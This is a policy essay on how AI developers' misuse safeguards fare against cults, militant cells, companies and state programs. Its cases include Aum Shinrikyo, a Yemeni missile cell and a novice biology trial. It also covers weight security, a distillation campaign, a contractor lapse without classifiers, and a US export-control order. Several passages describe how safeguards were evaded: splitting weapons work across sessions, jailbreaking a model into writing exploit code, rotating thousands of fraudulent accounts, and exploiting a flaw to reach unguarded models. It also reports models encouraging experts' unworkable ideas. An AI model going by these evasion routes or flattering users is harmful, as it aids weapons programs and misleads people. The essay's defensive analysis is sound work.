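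The cult was also willing to spend millions of dollars on these weapons. The head of its biological program had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to PhD studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the production plants, probably often without knowing what they were making.

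The cult first tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it produced 450 tonnes of liquid, which members sprayed from trucks near two US naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, among other places. Nobody seems to have become ill. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained or isolated the right bacterium.

In 1992 the cult turned to anthrax but acquired only a harmless strain used in vaccines. Two members later said the team knew this and planned to genetically engineer it to be lethal, a task Bleek considers almost certainly beyond them. The cult sprayed the anthrax too, at one point from the roof of its own building. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until 1995.

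The cult's chemists had more success than its biologists. They made sarin, a nerve agent, and the cult killed people with it in Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995, members released it on the Tokyo subway. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe.

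### Which failures advice could have changed

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Could advice alone have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium | Mostly access | Only partly: members avoided official collections because they feared being traced, and reportedly knew that their anthrax was harmless |
| Other microbes contaminated at least some of the botulinum cultures | Laboratory skill | Partly: an adviser can suggest causes, but the staff must still do the work |
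| Leaders ordered mass production and attacks without evidence that the product worked | Organisation | Probably not: the botulinum liquid had no effect on mice, and they sprayed it anyway |
| Leaders dismantled the laboratories in 1990 because they expected a police raid | Organisation | No |
| Members dispersed both the biological material and the sarin badly | Knowledge and engineering | Quite possibly |

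An honest adviser might have told Asahara's followers to stop and check their product, but AI models have not always been that honest. *Bio hazards* reports that when experts proposed an unworkable idea to Anthropic's models, the company's evaluators found that the models often elaborated on it encouragingly. Such encouragement would have been of little use to Aum Shinrikyo, which already went ahead without results.

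Bleek emphasises that the cult would probably have failed even if it had solved any one of its biological problems, because others remained. Suppose a project has five stages and a group has a 20% chance of getting through each. Its chance of completing all five is about 0.03%. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 80%, the total rises only to 0.13%. But if it raises the chance at every stage to 40%, the total rises to about 1%, more than thirty times the original chance. A developer that tests only the hardest stage could therefore overlook a model that helps a little at every stage.

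Advice might have mattered most in the sarin attack, because the cult had already made the weapon. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that members had not worked out where and how to release the sarin. According to Transformer, the cult's original plan could have killed hundreds of people and potentially thousands. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that the operational side of such attacks is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most AI evaluations test.

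Historians draw different lessons from Aum's failures with biological weapons. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that mass-casualty bioterrorism must be much harder than many people had claimed if a group with so much money and motivation could not carry it out. Bleek agrees that it is hard but attributes the failures as much to bungling, which a later group might avoid, as to this difficulty. He also notes that the cult kept trying for years, and warns that failed attacks may come before successful ones.

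The case also suggests that trained people might have some use for a chatbot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2023 that scientifically knowledgeable users don't need AI to produce known pathogens. The head of Aum's program was scientifically knowledgeable by most standards but failed to produce one. His training was in viruses, while both of his projects involved bacteria. A specialist in one field can be close to a beginner in a neighbouring one, though it is unclear how much a chatbot would help someone who mainly lacks practice.

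### Between novice and state

Aum had far more money than the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who works alone with less than $30,000. Even $3 million would be a hundred times that limit. Of the tiers above novice in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Aum comes closest to "somewhat capable groups", which have tens of researchers, PhD-level expertise in narrow fields and possibly a laboratory like a university's. The cult fit this description better in money and staff than in expertise. On the features Zhang uses, it would score high for organisation, money and time but only moderately for knowledge of the field.

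Aum also falls between Anthropic's two threat models. It wanted known weapons, as in CB-1, but its resources were closer to those of the teams in CB-2. Its questions about known agents would probably have triggered a classifier designed for novices. But to get a universal jailbreak, the cult could easily have spent the fifty hours that one took in Anthropic's public challenge, or paid more than the company's top bounty. A safeguard may therefore cover the right subjects for a group like Aum and still be too easy for it to bypass.

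### Three missile programs in northern Yemen

Anthropic described a present-day group of this kind in its September 2026 report on misuse. The company calls it GTG-87001, a cell in northern Yemen that was working on three weapons:

- a guided rocket that homes in on its target at the end of its flight and uses a flight computer comparable to a phone's
- a multi-stage ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres
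- a family of missiles called R2000, one version of which was to carry a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound

The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write programs that steer and stabilise a vehicle in flight. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code.

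Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The members hid the software's purpose and divided the work among many sessions so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic had designed its best-known safeguards, the ASL-3 classifiers, for a different class of weapon, so the case provides little evidence of how well those classifiers work. The company has since introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

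The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, and it doesn't estimate how much time Claude saved. The failure fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that combining the parts of a weapon is harder than obtaining instructions for them. But she also says a program must test, fail and adapt to succeed, and the cell was doing this. A model that can explain a failed test may speed up that learning.

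Anthropic found the cell through its own investigations, banned the accounts it could link to the group, and shared what it knew with governments and companies. By then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline and needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software, so it could keep using the toolkit after the ban. A chatbot's advice may be worth little to a novice who can no longer ask about the next problem, but working software remains useful for years, and its owners can copy it and pass it on.

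Governments or United Nations panels have usually discovered such programs by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic saw this one while the engineers were still writing the software.

### What a sponsor would change

Anthropic does not say that the Yemeni cell has a sponsor. If a government were supplying parts and engineers, the 2,000-kilometre goal would be more credible and the cell could recover from failures more easily. Other governments could also put pressure on the sponsor if they could identify it. If the cell was working alone, the case would show how far a group had got without a state's help.

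State backing would not change what the software does. As with the espionage groups, a developer would probably learn of a sponsor only through an investigation, and by then it would be too late for a classifier to apply Anthropic's 2025 exclusion of groups with state-level backing.

Even an investigation may not establish whether an attacker has state backing. The same report describes GTG-27005, a team in Russia that used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. Members claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other state programs, but Anthropic could not verify this. It judged that they were probably freelancers with ties to a regional university, and that they did both civilian and military work. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them contained only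 ordinary freelance work.

The code would be equally dangerous whether the team was state-backed, as claimed, or only boasting to impress clients. It therefore makes more sense for a developer to define attackers by their people, money and equipment than by who pays them.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on what novices can do comes from a trial that the research non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

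Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without it. In cell culture, where the models could give clear instructions, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it.

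The participants did worst where they most needed to judge the models' answers. One task required choosing pieces of DNA, and the models often gave them wrong sequences. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts could spot such errors and ask better questions, which would help explain why AI seems to speed up trained researchers more than it helped these novices. The critics argue for planning around people with some expertise for this reason. But the trial included no experts, so it can't confirm that they gain more, and *Bio hazards* reports that the field still lacks good data on the question.

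The figures also show that a group may find a capable member without any uplift. If 20 recruits each had a 5.2% chance of completing the tasks, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 66%. With the internet group's rate of 6.6%, it is about 74%. An organisation can keep whoever turns out to be good at the work if it can provide a fully equipped laboratory and weeks of paid time, as Hong and colleagues did. A lone novice has neither. These estimates are only a rough guide, because the participants never had to combine the tasks into a single project.

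The trial is a poor guide to what novices can do today, because much more capable models have come out since mid-2025. Joe Torres, one of its senior authors, said in May 2026 that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. Active Site planned a follow-up for later in the year and was particularly interested in skilled AI users. Developers can't assume that the 2025 result still holds, so it is reasonable to keep planning for novice attackers. But the trial is no evidence that a safeguard that stops novices would also stop the most dangerous users.

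### What a standard for this group would require

A standard for the middle group would be based on a different attacker, such as a team of twenty people, three of them with PhDs in neighbouring fields, with $5 million, their own laboratory and three years. The description would not mention a sponsor, so it would cover state proxies of that size without anyone having to prove a link to a government.

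The test questions would change too, because a novice needs help from the beginning, while a partly trained team asks about the problems its own members can't solve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separately measuring help with information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure, and reporting the results for each type of user. A test limited to information would miss both the Yemeni cell's questions about its failed launch and the planning help that might have made Aum's sarin attack deadlier.

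Red-teamers would work as a group, using many accounts and dividing a project into harmless-looking jobs as the cell did. To catch them, a developer would have to connect activity across sessions and accounts. The results should include how much usable work the team finished before anyone noticed. If the developer banned every account on day 30 but the team had completed its software on day 20, the safeguard would have failed.

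The standard would also have to cover some conventional weapons, which the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons leave out. Brobst wants companies to hire specialists in these weapons, restrict the translation of technical manuals, and help the authorities identify suspicious accounts even when their owners have broken no rule. The first proposal is cheap. The other two could affect historians, mine-clearance teams and journalists in war zones, so they need much better evidence that they would help. Missile guidance software is an easier place to start, because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask for it.

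Finally, a developer would need evidence about partly trained people in a real laboratory. It could repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with biologists from neighbouring fields, using the same harmless virus, and put some of them in teams. This would cost more than a trial with students, but it would directly test whether a model can supply the expertise missing from a team like Aum's.

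## Leaving state programs to weight security and governments

A developer that doesn't design its misuse safeguards to withstand state programs has to guard the model weights, control who opens an account, or rely on governments to act. Weight security is the easiest of these to assess because RAND has published a scale for it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels in 2024, one for each of its five categories of attacker. Experts from AI companies, the security industry and government helped draw up the levels. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

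| Level | What the system can probably withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, a log of who has had access |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
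| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

RAND's top level, SL5, requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim that the system would stop such operations. Even so, RAND concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community. One difficulty is that developers have to serve customers of a commercial model over the internet, while SL5 calls for keeping the weights off any outside network wherever possible. RAND recommended developing special hardware to reconcile the two.

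The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Public records don't settle the question. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

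*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first version of the SL5 requirements for data centres. Companies now know what to aim for, but they still have to build the security to meet those requirements. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program to give the United States the option of protecting AI systems against the most capable states.

Even perfectly secure weights would not protect everything a state might want. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an employee can pass on some of the know-how behind a model in a short conversation, and that such leaks could make dangerous capabilities easier to reach.

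### When both kinds of protection leave states out

In February 2026, Anthropic was protecting its weights against most non-state attackers. A second employee had to approve access to the weights, staff devices ran only approved software, and the network limited how fast data could leave. The company did not aim to stop nation-state attackers, or insiders who had or could request access to systems that process the weights. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) is meant to stop disgruntled employees, so in this respect Anthropic was aiming for less than SL3.

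The limit on outgoing data can help without making theft impossible. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the network lets out one megabyte per second. A thief would need about 23 days to copy the model, which gives the security team time to notice. An insider who could get around the limit would not face that delay.

If a developer excludes states from its misuse safeguards because it relies on weight security to stop them, its weights have to be secure against states. Anthropic's February report excluded targeted state programs from its goals for both misuse safeguards and weight security. Anthropic had therefore not promised to stop a state weapons program from opening accounts and looking for a jailbreak, or from stealing the weights. The existing protections would still hinder such a program, but nobody had set a standard for how much.

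The company could defend both exclusions only by showing that its models were of little use to states. It made this argument in 2025, but by June 2026 it expected Mythos 5 to speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons. Weight security is also a poor substitute for misuse safeguards because it does not stop a state that can get what it needs through an ordinary account.

### The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba-linked operators

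Regional bans are meant to keep certain states from opening such accounts, and Anthropic can require identity documents when it sees signs that a user is in an unsupported country or reselling access. The largest known test of these controls is a campaign to copy Claude's abilities by distillation, or training one model on another's answers.

Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. They made Claude write out its reasoning with a fixed prompt, then used the results to help train Alibaba's Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. The operators had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved to the other.

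Anthropic does not say that Alibaba was acting for the Chinese government, so the case isn't evidence of a state attack. But if a well-funded company in a banned country can replace thousands of accounts, a state program can presumably replace the few dozen it would need for a weapons project.

Distillation gives a state another way around both kinds of protection. RAND lists it as a way to steal weights because the thief ends up with a similar model, but the thief uses the same interface as any customer. The copy does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, so a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens would not prevent this.

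Anthropic noticed the campaign partly because it was enormous. A weapons program that needed 300 exchanges would produce about 1/500,000 as much traffic, so account checks for bulk use would probably miss it.

Some state users reached Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, was secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own model's. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, used the service to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance. DeepSeek, a third Chinese company, forwarded requests from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. Anthropic could not have checked these users' identities because they weren't its customers.

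The same investigation has more encouraging evidence about safeguards on the model itself. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, but the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its staff thought those had weaker safeguards. Forcing a capable organisation to switch models is useful even though the campaign continued, but a state that specifically needed Fable might have tried for longer.

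### Eleven months of contractor access without classifiers

Vetting can fail without anyone forging a document. During an eleven-month lapse, some 50,000 contractors had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic models that were running without biological classifiers, according to The Next Web's account of the company's August 2026 risk report. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, so they could have asked about anything.

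Anthropic found that many of the vendors that vetted these people could not have screened out even the novices in its CB-1 threat model. It thought an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them, for example as a red-teamer. The job would have given a state's candidate access to a model without safeguards and a plausible excuse for asking about weapons.

To search the conversations afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that a person had sent. The results were:

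- 1,197 conversations flagged as high risk
- 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same platforms
- 378 from deliberate red-teaming
- 62 left over

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a few conversations had possible dual uses. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

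The review would have been least likely to expose a state's scientist hired as a red-teamer, because staff read only 30 of the red-teamers' 378 conversations.

Anthropic also learned from an outside tip that contractors at its vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological questions. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip.

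Anthropic has since raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", and now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. It deserves credit for publishing this. But a developer that relies on vetting to keep state scientists away from its models needs to know who has access, and for eleven months Anthropic did not know enough about tens of thousands of people with access.

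### The export-control order of June 2026

Governments can act against foreign states in ways no company can, but the US government's most forceful intervention so far was against a developer. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied everywhere, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

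Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule for exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Legally, then, the order concerned foreign states, which are attackers that Anthropic's weapons safeguards do not cover.

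According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government issued its order to suspend access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to get past its safeguards. They had made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied across the industry.

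A senior administration official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release and said it had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. Lutnick's letter contained no technical finding that would let outsiders decide between the two accounts. If Anthropic's tests are right, blocking this jailbreak kept very little from a foreign intelligence service, though officials may also have worried about what the next jailbreak would expose.

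Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

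### What the order shows about who decides

Before June, Anthropic decided for itself which attackers its safeguards should withstand. The order showed that the government could overrule that decision within hours. The government could also choose who got the models back. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

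No published standard governed the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that the order came ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had already helped to red-team Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, a report of a much narrower jailbreak led to the model being taken offline.

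Pre-release testing is still valuable, because officials may know what a foreign program needs. But testers can agree that safeguards are strong without agreeing on whom they should stop. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre called Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The department, however, warned in its letter of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both could be right if the centre was thinking of ordinary criminals and the department was thinking of a well-staffed spy agency. A shared attacker model would have exposed the difference before the release.

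The government's legal authority is uncertain too. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill that would let it regulate remote use, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked the power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

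Export controls are also badly suited to stopping state-backed attackers. The order barred both a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer, but it did not cover an American citizen secretly working for Russia. It left Anthropic's other models available, although state hackers had been using them. The government also depended on Anthropic to identify who was seeking access.

The officials seem to have recognised this. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity to the US government. If Anthropic falls short, the department can restore the controls. The government thus returned part of the work of dealing with state-backed attackers to a developer that had hoped to leave it to the government.

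### Government users with fewer restrictions

Developers and officials who say that safeguards should keep states out mean only some states. Anthropic offers Claude Gov, a version trained to refuse fewer requests related to national security, to users who hold at least a Secret clearance and work on approved government networks. In February 2026, Anthropic was not monitoring how they used it. Lutnick's June exemptions likewise went to American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure.

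There are good reasons to treat these users differently. The US government vets them, they have lawful defensive work to do, and Anthropic could hardly expect to read their classified conversations. But the arrangement replaces the developer's safeguards with government supervision. A foreign intelligence service that recruited a cleared employee could gain access to a model that refuses fewer requests and that its developer doesn't monitor.

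The exemptions also make "state-backed attacker" both a political and a technical term. If a Pentagon scientist and a Chinese military scientist asked the same question about a toxin, an American company would help the first and block the second. A Chinese company would probably do the reverse. According to Sobhan, some European politicians raised a related concern in June, when they called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

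A standard for withstanding state-backed attackers should specify which states it covers. It could cover any government user the developer has not expressly approved. That wording would include allies who try to get around the controls, and it would require the developer to disclose which governments get special treatment.

### A duty to slow, detect and report

Governments have intelligence and legal powers that companies lack, and RAND doubts that a developer could reach SL5 without their help. These are good reasons not to expect a developer to stop the most capable states alone, but it can still slow a state program and detect and report some of the program's activity.

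A developer's findings can be useful even to a well-informed government. In another case from its September report, Anthropic found someone in China using Claude to study foreign microwave weapons and draft briefings for senior party, military or security officials. An agency that already followed those weapons might have learned from the user's questions what the Chinese side did not yet know.

Detection also becomes more likely the longer a program uses a model. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of noticing the program in any month of use, independent of the other months. Over two years of monthly use, the chance of noticing it at least once is about 92%. If the program asks its questions in only two of those months, the chance falls to 19%. A duty to detect would therefore be most effective against programs that come to depend on a model, and much less effective against a team that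 needs a few answers.

A legal duty could require four things of developers:

- keep a record of dangerous requests, including those from staff, contractors and approved customers
- look for connected activity across accounts, not just at single requests
- notify a named authority within a fixed time once the evidence passes a stated threshold
- publish how long it took to find and remove the attackers it caught

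The contractor gap shows why records belong on the list. If the log of flagged requests had stayed on, Anthropic could have found the problem without searching 133 million exchanges afterwards. Keeping such a log running would take very few resources.

Other parts of the duty would have greater drawbacks. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this policy has "real costs" with customers. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want their conversations deleted. A developer could perhaps keep only the conversations that a classifier flags, but it would then lose the ones the classifier misses, which matter most when the attacker is a state.

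The threshold for reporting users should depend on what they are doing as well as where they work. Most of the research that Anthropic linked to adversarial state institutions was ordinary civilian science, and a company that reported every virologist at a foreign state laboratory would give an intelligence service the names of many people who had done nothing wrong. "Malicious activity", the phrase in Sobhan's account, is too broad a threshold because it includes common fraud. Anthropic's promise to notify officials of "significant" jailbreaks and misuse patterns is narrower, but it lets the company decide what is significant.

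A badly written duty could even discourage developers from looking, since a company that must report whatever it finds could lose its models by doing so. Anthropic's experience in June will not have reassured its competitors, though in that case Amazon made the report. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring developers to do a minimum amount of searching and by treating those that report promptly more leniently than those that conceal what they find.

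A government may sometimes want the company to keep watching an account instead of banning it, but the model would then go on helping a suspected weapons program. For dangerous biology, it would be safer to block the answers first and let officials ask the company to delay other steps, such as a ban. There is more room for judgement in espionage cases, as long as someone warns the victims.

These objections are reasons to limit what companies must keep and report, and to give the receiving authority clear rules, but they don't justify leaving states out of monitoring altogether. Some of this work is currently voluntary or specific to one company. Anthropic accepted its reporting commitments under pressure, and a state that finds Claude too closely watched can try a developer without such commitments. A common duty would make switching less useful, at least among developers in countries that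 adopted it.
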